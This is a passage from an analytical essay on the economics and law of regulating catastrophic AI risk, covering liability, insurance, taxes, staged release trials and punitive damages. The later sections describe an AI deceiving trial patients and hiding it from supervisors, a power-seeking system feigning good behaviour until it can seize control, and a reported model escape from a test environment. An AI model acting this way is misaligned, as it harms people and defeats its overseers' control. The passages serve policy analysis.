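| $100 billion | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| $250 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Break-even under negligence |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes under negligence, break-even under strict liability |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

Negligence has this advantage only if a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care. If Weil is right that courts will look for established safety techniques, taking a newly invented precaution does not reduce the developer's liability.

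Economists also disagree about whether strict liability or negligence leads to more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under strict liability if care costs money, as safety testing does, rather than effort. A company that has spent money on care has less left for a court to take, which makes care a little cheaper. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the break-even point under strict liability from $500 billion to $499.5 billion.

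### Going ahead when it shouldn't

The developer also has too much incentive to build the models in the first place. Shavell's example was an electric company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. Suppose the models are worth $1 billion a year, all of which the developer collects. Even with the precaution, they cost society $1.5 billion a year ($500 million for the precaution and $1 billion in expected harm), so it would be better not to run them. But the developer runs them without the precaution because it expects to lose only $200 million.

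A safety rule requiring the precaution helps but doesn't solve this problem. The developer pays $500 million for the precaution and expects to lose another $100 million in court, so it still comes out $400 million ahead on average. Shavell saw this as a general weakness of safety regulation, since a company that follows the rules doesn't have to bear the expected cost of the remaining accidents. Solving the problem requires either charging the developer for the remaining risk or forbidding the activity.

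Some precautions make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Being able to shut down every copy of a model within a day, for example, might cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. If the disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, this precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society, but nothing to a developer with $100 billion in assets, which would go bankrupt either way. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies accidents where injurers affect the size of the harm, and finds that it might be best to completely ban the activity for people who couldn't pay for the harm.

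### Making developers insure

A government could instead require the developer to insure itself. The developer won't do so voluntarily, for the same reason it won't buy the precaution: most of the money would go toward losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for such losses. For the developer with $100 billion facing a $1 trillion harm, the share is 90%. Full cover at a fair premium would cost it $2 billion a year, but without insurance it expects to lose only $200 million a year.

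Compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to take precautions, but only up to the sum covered. In Shavell's 2005 example, a person with $100,000 might cause $1 million of harm. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to him if he has no insurance. If he has $500,000 of cover, and the insurer adjusts the premium to his precautions, it is worth $500. Likewise, if the law required the developer to hold assets and insurance totalling $200 billion, the precaution would be worth $200 million to it, and it would still decline. The developer would take the precaution only if the total reached $500 billion, whether or not anyone would sell a policy that large.

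This depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, the developer is like the factory whose premium was the same with or without a filter. Shavell describes an electric company with $200 million that the law requires to carry a $1 billion policy. The company might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk. Even a partial policy can weaken the incentive, because someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

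Insurance is still useful when the insurer can't observe how careful a developer is, because the premium reflects the average danger. A developer whose models earn $1 billion a year won't run them if full cover costs $2 billion. Compulsory insurance can therefore discourage people from starting a dangerous activity while making those who do start more careless. For AI, the effect on care depends largely on whether an insurer can inspect a developer's security and testing as easily as it can check that a factory has sprinklers.

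A minimum-asset rule avoids the carelessness because the developer's own money is at stake. Shavell objects that it shuts out people who should take part. A chemical plant might be able to cause $2 million of damage, but have so small a chance of an accident that the expected loss is only $100,000. A law requiring $2 million in assets would keep out someone who could easily pay $100,000. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best insurance rule always beats the best asset rule if insurers can observe care. If they can't, either may be better.

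For frontier AI, a $500 billion asset minimum would also concentrate power further by leaving the field to a few of the world's richest companies. Shavell's objection applies less to companies than to poor drivers, because companies can raise capital or borrow against expected profits, while a driver can't borrow against the pleasure of driving. Shavell also thought asset requirements did more harm than good if the only victims were a company's own customers, who can pay less for a dangerous product. That argument doesn't apply to people who catch an engineered disease, because they haven't bought the product.

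Shavell mentions other ways to reach someone with more to lose. Courts can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent is rich and can control what the subsidiary does. The state can threaten executives with prison, though prison is expensive for society. Weil would add punitive damages for near misses, because courts could never collect the full damages after a disaster. Shavell found a flaw in every remedy he considered and suspected that a combination would work best.

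### Why use both

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) considers liability and regulation when the regulator has imperfect information and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay damages. In this model, neither approach is better in every case, and using both is generally better than using either alone.

An example with ten developers shows how liability and regulation can make up for each other's weaknesses. Each developer has $100 billion in assets, and a security audit costing $50 million a year would make a $20 billion data theft less likely. Nine developers already have good security, so the audit cuts their yearly chance of a theft by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $20 million. The tenth has poor security, so the audit cuts its chance by a full percentage point, which is worth $200 million. The regulator can't tell which developer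 has poor security. If it orders all ten to hold the audit, they spend $500 million to prevent $380 million of expected harm. If it relies on liability instead, the tenth developer buys the audit because it expects to be held liable for a theft and has the assets to pay, while the other nine sensibly don't. But liability would not get any of the ten to take the $500 million precaution against a $1 trillion disaster, since none could pay for that much damage, so the regulator should order that precaution.

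The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1990 without assuming that some companies can't pay damages. They studied negligence when companies are unsure what standard of care a court will apply. A developer that doesn't know whether a court would expect three months of safety testing or six may do too little and hope for a lenient judge. A regulation requiring at least three months stops it from doing less, and the fear of a lawsuit still pushes it towards more. They concluded that a regulator should set a lower minimum when companies also face liability than when regulation is the only safeguard.

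### Chen and Hua on AI products

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua 2024, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2026) applies this kind of analysis to semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In the model, either the human user or the AI can make a mistake that injures a third party. The AI also brings a small risk of harm so large that nobody could make the company pay for all of it. The company chooses how much to let the AI do and how much to spend on safety research.

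Chen and Hua find that society can gain if courts make a company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. Suppose that letting a fleet of cars drive themselves on motorways causes $10 million a year in ordinary crashes and adds $5 million a year in expected extreme harm, perhaps because a hacker could seize every car at once. Because its assets are limited, the company expects to pay only $1 million of that $5 million. If it also pays $10 million for the crashes, motorway driving costs it $11 million instead of the true $15 million, and it will switch the feature on too readily. If it pays $14 million for the crashes, its total cost is the true $15 million.

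The same surcharge can reward some kinds of safety research. Better perception software might halve both kinds of harm, which would save society $7.5 million a year. With the surcharge, the company would save the same amount. Chen and Hua call this kind of research balanced, and they find that a well-designed liability rule can lead a company to choose the right amount of it and the right degree of autonomy. They also find that the surcharge can sometimes be worthwhile even when it reduces research.

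But the company could also do research that only helps stop the hacker. If it halved that risk, society would save $2.5 million a year but the company would save only $500,000. A larger surcharge on ordinary crashes wouldn't help, because the research doesn't prevent them. Chen and Hua conclude that liability can't produce a fully efficient result in this case and that rules limiting the extreme risk directly can do better.

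How far this applies to frontier AI depends on whether the same safety research prevents both everyday accidents and catastrophes. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully might prevent both everyday mistakes and a loss of control, and ordinary lawsuits would give developers a reason to pay for it. Work on stopping a model from helping with biological weapons prevents almost no everyday accidents, so lawsuits over bad medical advice would give developers no reason to fund it. The analogy with cars is also loose because a carmaker decides how much its cars do on their own, while a frontier developer leaves many such decisions to thousands of other businesses.

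*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) extends the argument to AI that develops in ways its designers didn't intend. It argues that because the companies involved may be unable to pay for the harm, the whole debate reduces to finding efficient safety regulation in advance. That seems right for harms bigger than any company's assets but too strong for smaller harms, because a solvent developer that expects to pay still has a reason to be careful.

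### What the models take for granted

The developer example gives the right answer only if someone knows the probabilities, and nobody knows that a precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the developer believes that the chance falls from 0.02% to 0.01%, the precaution is worth only $100 million to it, and it declines even if it could pay the full $1 trillion. More wealth or insurance doesn't help when a company underestimates the danger, unless an insurer with a higher estimate of the risk sets the premium.

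A regulator may be wrong too. If the lower figures are correct, requiring the precaution wastes $400 million a year. If the higher figures are correct, omitting it costs $500 million a year in expected harm, net of the savings. These losses are close, so comparing them gives little reason to prefer either mistake. The better argument for leaning towards restriction is that the disaster would be irreversible, whereas a regulator can repeal a wasteful rule the next year.

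Leaving the decision to developers also tends to leave it to the most optimistic one. Suppose ten developers make honest estimates of a model's danger, some too high and some too low. Those who think it dangerous hold back, and the one with the lowest estimate releases it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence, a race for market share and the hope of a government bailout among the problems of a young industry full of venture-backed startups. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI, and thinks insurers could correct some of these problems.) In the earlier example, if the developer's owners expect the government to save half of their $100 billion, the precaution is worth only $50 million to them.

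People can also be more careful than the models predict. Shavell's injurer cares only about money, so the worst that can happen to him is bankruptcy. The head of an AI company who thinks an engineered epidemic could kill her children has a non-financial reason to spend the $500 million. A disaster might also lead governments to shut down the industry, and the owners would then lose their future profits whatever a court did. It is hard to work out from theory how much these motives matter, and the record of other hazardous industries is a better guide to what companies do when they can't pay.

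The models also need a figure for the harm. If a court counted only the losses it could measure, and valued a $1 trillion disaster at $300 billion, the precaution would be worth $300 million even to a company with unlimited assets, which would turn it down. Any figure for deaths and other losses that money can't replace is partly a matter of choice. A regulator can limit the chance of disaster without naming a price for it. But when it decides whether to spend another $500 million to cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.01%, it implicitly puts a price on the disaster.

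## Economic models of taxes, testing and permission to release

A regulator who wants less of a harmful activity can put a price on it or cap the amount. Either approach can go wrong if she misjudges what it costs companies to cut back. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price does better than a cap.

Suppose a cement plant's dust does $100 of harm per ton at the level the regulator is aiming for. The regulator expects that removing one more ton would also cost $100, so the target is right on average. But the true cost is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower, and only the company knows which. Each extra ton costs $2 more to remove than the one before. Under a cap, the plant meets the target whatever the cost. Under a tax of $100 a ton, it stops 10 tons short of the target when costs are high and goes 10 tons past it when they are low.

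If each extra ton of dust does $8 more harm than the one before, the 10 tons that a high-cost plant fails to remove do $1,400 of harm and save the company $1,100. The tax leaves society $300 worse off than the cap. If harm rises by only 50 cents a ton, the same 10 tons do $1,025 of harm, and the tax comes out $75 ahead. The differences are the same when costs turn out low. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap gives both figures:

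Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs (20², or 400), c is how fast the cost of removing another ton rises ($2), and b is how fast the harm from another ton rises ($8 or $0.50). The tax is better when c is larger than b.

A limit works better than a tax when each extra unit does much more harm than the last, because a small error in the tax lets through a few extra units that do a great deal of damage. The harm from AI systems' electricity use probably rises gently, since one more data centre does about as much damage as the last. The harm from help with biological weapons may rise very steeply. A model that knows slightly more biology may add almost nothing to the danger until it knows enough to guide an amateur through the whole process. A limit is safer there, provided someone knows roughly where the steep rise begins.

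In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect whether a tax or a cap is better, unless harm and costs tend to move together. The company responds to its own costs under a tax and to the limit under a cap, so a mistake about the harm does equal damage either way. The formula therefore leaves out the main dispute about AI, which is over how much harm it will do.

### A developer who thinks the danger is small

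Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. Like Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but they think such fears are overblown. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) documents substantial disagreement among experts and the public about AI's economic effects, which should be easier to predict than a catastrophe.

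Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this kind of disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. One developer sells an AI system to many households and charges them as much as they are willing to pay. Each user adds a little to a harm that falls on everybody, and nobody knows how large the harm will be. The developer is more optimistic than society, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is.

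Suppose a system is worth $5 billion to its users, its developer would earn that same amount by releasing it, and the release might cause $1 trillion of harm. Society puts the chance of that at 1%, so it expects $10 billion of harm and would rather the system not be released. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, so it would expect to pay only $1 billion even if the law made it pay for all the harm and it had the money. It therefore expects to gain $4 billion and releases the system to everyone without a trial, as it would at any estimate below 0.5%.

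This developer can pay, but, as with the precaution in the previous section, the threat of damages deters it only in proportion to its own estimate of the danger. A court could correct for this by charging ten times the harm. But a developer who put the chance at 0.01% would need a multiple of 100, and one who agreed with society would need no multiple. A multiple of ten would stop that last developer from making many worthwhile releases. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help, because they could lower the charge by claiming to be worried.

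Weil and other advocates of liability see it as a strength that liability doesn't depend on forecasts. Legislators who disagree about the danger can still pass a liability law, and a developer who is sure its system is safe should have little to fear from one. This is a good argument that such a law could pass, but a weaker one that it would be effective, since it least deters the developers who are most confident that their systems are safe, and some of them will be wrong. Compulsory insurance would stop this release if the insurer shared society's estimate, since the premium would be at least $10 billion.

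Guerreiro and colleagues also study a developer that can never pay more than its sales revenue, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. If the most it could pay were $5 billion, even a developer that shared society's 1% estimate would expect to pay only $50 million.

### Testing on some users first

The state could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. In the example, a $10 billion charge on a release worth $5 billion makes the developer keep the system off the market. So a tax on expected harm can produce the right final decision, though it needs a correction if the developer itself would suffer some of the harm. But it leads to the wrong number of people trying the system first.

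The model has two periods. In the short run, the developer can release the system to part of the population, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the long run, the developer can release it to everyone or withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes more people to any harm.

For example, suppose that both periods count equally, and that a trial on a share s of the population has a √s chance of revealing whether the system is dangerous. A trial on a quarter of the population then has a 50% chance. If the trial reveals nothing, society keeps the system off the market. Trying the system on everyone costs society $5 billion on average, so a trial on a share s costs s × $5 billion. An answer is worth $4.95 billion on average, because 99% of the time it will be that the system is safe. Society does best with a trial on 24.5% of the population.

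A developer who pays the expected-harm tax during the trial faces the same costs as society. But it expects good news 99.9% of the time, so it values the trial's result at $4.995 billion and wants to test on 25% of the population. The difference from society's preferred trial size is too small to worry about, but it grows when the developer and society disagree about harms that are fairly likely. If the possible harm were $20 billion, and society put its chance at 50% and the developer at 10%, society would want a trial on about 6% of the population and the developer would want one on about 20%. The regulator could adjust the tax to fix this only if it knew the developer's beliefs.

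Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the number of users, set in two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected benefit of the system with the expected harm, using society's estimates. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release to everyone. If not, the regulator allows a trial of the size that is best for society.
2. Once the results are in, the regulator updates its estimate and either approves a full release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

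The rule works because an optimistic developer always wants at least as many users as the regulator allows. The developer will fill the trial to the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is. The rule also doesn't depend on the developer having enough money to pay damages.

This result depends on the regulator being right, because every outcome is evaluated using society's beliefs. If the developer's 0.1% estimate were correct in the example, a full release would be worth about $9 billion over the two periods, compared with about $3.5 billion under the trial rule. If society's 1% estimate were correct, an immediate full release would roughly break even, while the trial would gain about $1.2 billion. On these figures, too much caution costs more than too little, but only because the developer can withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous. If it couldn't,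 the immediate release would lose $10 billion on average.

When a release can't be undone, a trial has no use in the model, because nobody could act on the result. The regulator either permits the release or forbids it. This applies to a developer that wants to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

The assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users suits a system that spreads false information, but it is harder to accept for the worst risks. If a system could guide someone through making a pathogen, one user may be enough, and a trial among well-meaning people would reveal nothing about what a terrorist could do with it. The regulator would have to consider who the testers were and ask some of them to look for dangerous uses. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos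 model meant to provide information about risks before wider deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the trials in their model. Anthropic ran it voluntarily, which also fits the model, because a developer who is worried enough will hold a trial on its own, though usually a larger one than society would want.

The paper also considers users who misjudge the harm to themselves. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 to a user but does $20 of damage to his memory or concentration. If he knew this, he would pay at most $30, which would give the developer some reason to fix the problem. If he doesn't know, he will pay up to $50, and the developer has even less reason to hold back. The paper again recommends trials and approval over taxes.

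### Why the same economists once preferred liability

An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that neither approval before release nor compulsory testing was enough. Liability alone would give the best result if developers could be made to pay for all the harm they caused. If they couldn't, combining compulsory testing with liability would come close, and developers wouldn't need permission to release.

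The change seems to come partly from a difference in the models' assumptions. The 2023 model assumes that the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the danger, so a developer facing unlimited liability makes the same calculation as society. The 2026 model drops that assumption, and liability loses its advantage.

The models also differ in what the developer decides. In the earlier model, the developer also chose how novel its system would be, and more novel systems were more uncertain. Approval came too late to change that choice, so developers still built systems that were too risky. In the 2026 model, the system already exists, and the only question is who gets to use it. The newer paper is therefore good evidence that a regulator should control releases when developers are overconfident, but not that controlling releases makes developers build safer systems. The earlier finding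 that approval alone does not stop developers from building systems that are too risky still stands, so some liability or limit on development may still be necessary.

### Taxes when everyone shares the same estimate

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) shows how much disagreement about risk matters. In its model, scientists can improve either of two rival technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk. If the state can tax each technology according to its expected harm, including harm nobody has yet seen, and scientists' competition for rewards causes no separate distortion, the tax produces the best result without a ban.

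Gans also compares the instruments under more realistic limits, where the state can tax only proven harm and injurers can't pay more than they gained. He ranks liability at least as high as a tax, a tax at least as high as a ban on use, and a ban on use above a ban on research. For example, suppose a technology is worth $10 billion a year today, would be worth $20 billion if researchers improved it, and does $15 billion of harm a year either way. Today's version does more harm than good, but the improved one would have a net benefit of $5 billion a year. A $15 billion tax stops people from using the technology now and still rewards scientists for improving it, whereas a ban on use removes that reward. A ban on research is worst because people keep using the harmful version and nobody improves it.

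Liability works better than the tax in his model because it also covers harms that nobody has proved yet. If the tax applies only to technologies proven harmful, users may switch to a rival that is just as dangerous but less well understood. The threat of being sued makes them consider that risk too, again assuming that they estimate it correctly.

The ranking applies when the benefits of a better version of the technology could outweigh the harm. If the harm in the example were $25 billion, no version would be worth using, so a ban would lose nothing. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition grows stronger as harm rises. A harm of $1 trillion from a system worth $5 billion is far outside the range in which he favours prices.

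### Waiting to learn, or learning by using

Testing limits how many people use a system at first. A government could also limit how quickly whole industries adopt it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should switch to a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster that some industries couldn't reverse.

In a worked example from one economic model, there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. It would then do damage each year worth one to five times the output of each industry using AI, and half of those industries would be unable to stop using it. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. So the least dangerous industries should adopt AI first,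 and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

Surprisingly, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The first is the assumption that more capable AI does more damage when things go wrong. The second is that fast growth makes the future so valuable that a permanent disaster would be a far greater loss than a few years' delay.

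In the paper's model, companies left alone would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this. With the paper's figures and the lower growth rate, an industry that would do damage worth three times its output, and bear a third of it, would owe about 71% of its output in the first year. At the higher growth rate it would owe five times its output, which amounts to a ban. A single tax rate for every industry often wouldn't work, because the companies that would do the most harm to others may bear the least of it themselves, as with a social media platform that profits from disinformation. The paper suggests keeping the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

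The 40- and 60-year figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. They depend on inputs that the paper describes as hugely uncertain, and on the assumption that society learns about the danger simply by waiting, whether or not anyone uses AI.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption and reaches different advice. Suppose AI tutors in schools are worth $10 billion a year, but there is a 30% chance that they do $50 billion of harm a year by stopping children from learning to think for themselves. The first year of use loses $5 billion on average. But if that year shows whether the tutors are harmful, and schools can drop them, the second year is worth $7 billion on average, because there is a 70% chance of keeping a tool worth $10 billion. Starting at once therefore gains $2 billion on average over two years. Learning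 through use is a reason to adopt faster, even for a regulator who expects a net loss in the first year.

If schools can't drop the tutors, they lose another $5 billion on average in the second year and shouldn't start using them. If the chance of harm is only 15% and schools still can't drop the tutors, the best plan is to begin with about 70% of schools and add the rest if no harm appears.

Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, because chatbots may be impossible to remove from them once established. Gans uses education to show that laboratory tests can't find some effects, because they depend on how students and teachers respond. Both could be right, which would favour introducing chatbots in some schools first and making sure those schools could stop using them.

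Gans finds no reason to rush a release in order to learn about a harm that researchers can discover without one. This applies to much of the worst misuse, because experts can check in a secure laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". That is a reasonable position for AI tutors if schools can stop using them, but he was also talking about risks in biology and cybersecurity, where it is much harder to defend.

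### What a tax could fall on

In the models, the state can tax harm directly or tax the number of users, but a real tax needs a base that officials can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews the possible bases, which vary greatly in how closely they match the harm the state cares about.

| What the tax falls on | Harm it is meant to address | How well it tracks the harm |
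|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water used by data centres | Higher bills and strained supplies nearby | Well, since utilities already meter both, but the same gallon does more harm in a dry region |
| Computing power bought from data centres | The same, for both training and use | Fairly well, but companies with their own data centres may escape it |
| Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Displacement | Loosely, since it also hits workers who use AI to do their jobs better |
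| Human-made data used in training | Unpaid use of creative work | Loosely, since nobody can easily say how much one work contributed |
| Unusually high profits | Catastrophic risks and misinformation | Hardly at all, since a careful developer pays as much as a careless one |

A tax works best on the least alarming of these harms. Ohio already has a similar charge, though it is a tariff, not a tax. Large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This discourages them from reserving power they may never need and limits what other customers pay for unused equipment.

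For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on excess profits mainly because it falls on the companies that gain most, though they accept that it isn't based on the cost of any particular harm. A tax on models above a certain size would target the risk more closely, but developers could redesign their systems to stay just below the threshold. A lower rate for models that pass safety tests would reward safety more directly, unless developers learned to pass the tests without making their models safer. Such a tax would require nearly everything that a licence requires, including a regulator who can design a good test.

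They would rather not tax some harms at all, because a price on discrimination or loss of privacy would suggest that some amount of either is acceptable as long as the company pays.

Taxes could also pay for the regulator. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, up to $10 million for 2026. A yearly levy of $30 million on each of five frontier developers would cover the 300 specialists in the previous section's example. The levy would do little to discourage any activity, but it would make a two-stage approval rule much easier to run.

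### A price on extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examines how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk at first. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point society should stop using the AI.

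When society should stop running the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as economists commonly assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with an extinction risk of about 4%. If the annual extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start in either case.

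Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses what people pay for safety to answer its title question. American policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce AI's existential risk was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations.

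His figures imply a Pigouvian tax far larger than the $5 billion the developer in the earlier example stood to earn. For about 340 million Americans, a 1% chance of extinction would cost $34 trillion, so a developer whose release added a 1-in-100,000 chance would owe $34 billion.

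## The legal argument for charging developers for disasters that have not happened

Jones's $34 billion tax would be due when a developer released its model, whether or not anything went wrong. Gabriel Weil wants courts to collect a similar charge later, after the model has caused an accident small enough for the developer to pay for. By then a jury would have seen one way the system fails, while a tax official setting the charge at release would have to guess how it might fail.

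### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Under American law, people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Judges call these activities abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability to them. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should treat developing frontier AI the same way.

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by looking at the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's value to society and whether it is common. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and nobody knows how to make a very capable one reliably safe, so it is reasonable to put frontier AI development in this category. Gabriel Weil still doesn't expect judges to do so unprompted,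 because they would first have to take a view of AI risk that they don't currently hold (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview). A legislature could write the rule into law.

Weil wants strict liability because he thinks the alternatives would let too many developers escape liability. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably win a negligence case, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Product liability sounds stricter, but a victim who claims the design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and for a frontier model there may not be one yet.

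### Paying for the near miss

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer that can't pay for a disaster won't be deterred by its full cost. Weil proposes addressing this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

In the main example in Weil (2024), *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough of them honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion on average, which makes $2 billion of expected harm. Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. That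 would be a strange windfall for the patients, and Weil suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

In the drug trial example, the developer pays the whole $2 billion in one lawsuit, which assumes that no other lawsuit is likely. If a widely used system might cause many accidents, the developer should pay only a share of the total for each one. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 billion, and the developer should also expect 20 accidents it can pay for. Each accident then adds a twentieth of the expected harm, or $5 billion, to what the developer owes. On average, these charges add up to $100 billion, which equals the expected harm. A developer that withdrew the system after the first accident would pay the $5 billion only once, but it would also have exposed the world to about a twentieth of the danger, assuming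 the system was equally dangerous throughout.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one plaintiff's award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, which is $100 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. If each of the 20 accidents does $50 million of damage, CT is $1 billion, and the victims of one accident together get a twentieth of N.

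The last fraction adjusts for how closely each accident is connected to the disaster. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of disaster, EP is 1. If they don't affect the risk of disaster, EP is 0. EA is the average EP across all the payable harm. Suppose that in ten of the 20 accidents the system deceives people, with an EP of 1, and in the other ten it makes arithmetic mistakes on tax returns, with an EP of 0. EA is then 0.5, so each case of deception adds $10 billion and each tax mistake adds nothing.

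Weil weights the awards this way because a developer will try hardest to prevent whatever costs it most. If every accident added $5 billion in damages, a developer might spend heavily on improving its system's arithmetic, which would do nothing to prevent a disaster. He wants the added damages to depend on whether the cheapest way to prevent an accident would also make the disaster less likely.

### Whether small accidents come first

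This approach depends on small accidents being frequent enough. If a developer should expect 20 of them and a 1% chance of disaster, there are 2,000 accidents for every disaster, and a rich company can pay the resulting award of $5 billion per accident. If it should expect only a one-in-ten chance of a single accident whose damages it could pay, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could collect. Weil's rule of thumb is that 1,000 small accidents per disaster let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten per disaster, he doubts that punitive damages would do much about the most extreme risks.

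Filan worried that a system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. For example, a capable system that wanted power might behave perfectly until it could seize it. Weil replied that such systems could still get caught. One might care only about its current task and not mind being discovered afterwards. Another might try to seize control too early and scam people for money before its developer shut it down. He added that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one probably would, and the developer couldn't be sure beforehand which kind it had.

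There is now some evidence for this from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. An accident like that has an identifiable victim and a loss that OpenAI can pay for, and it is plausibly informative about the risk of losing control of a more capable system.

Biological weapons fit the scheme less well. If the pathogen used in an attack fails to spread, it might sicken only the attacker, who is unlikely to sue. Weil accepts that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before AI systems are released, as the United States does for drugs.

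### Fewer accidents, but the same danger

A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. For example, it might train a system never to lie to patients in drug trials without fixing whatever caused the lying.

The formula gives some protection against this. If the developer halves the number of accidents but N stays at $100 billion, the award for each remaining accident doubles and the total bill stays the same. But that works only if the jury can tell that N hasn't changed, and it fails completely if the developer eliminates every accident that could lead to a lawsuit. Weil told Filan that he worried about this failure mode. He sees no strong reason to think it likely, but he offers little evidence either way. Developers fix the failures that embarrass them first, so the problem seems more serious than he allows.

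### What a jury would have to know

Each award also depends on the estimated chance of disaster, and would fall from $5 billion to $500 million if the estimate were 0.1% instead of 1%. Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries do in other technical cases. The jury would have to decide what the developer should have thought the chance was when it released the system, since by the time of the trial everyone knows that the disaster didn't occur.

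He has two replies to people who doubt that juries can estimate the danger. First, a regulator deciding how strict to be must also estimate it, and must do so before anything has failed. Second, juries don't need to be accurate in each case. A developer responds to the damages it expects to pay, so it is enough if their errors roughly cancel out.

The first reply is good. The second is incomplete, because a developer can't pay more than it has. If nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $50 billion, the average award is $5 billion, as it should be. But a developer with $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $2 billion on average.

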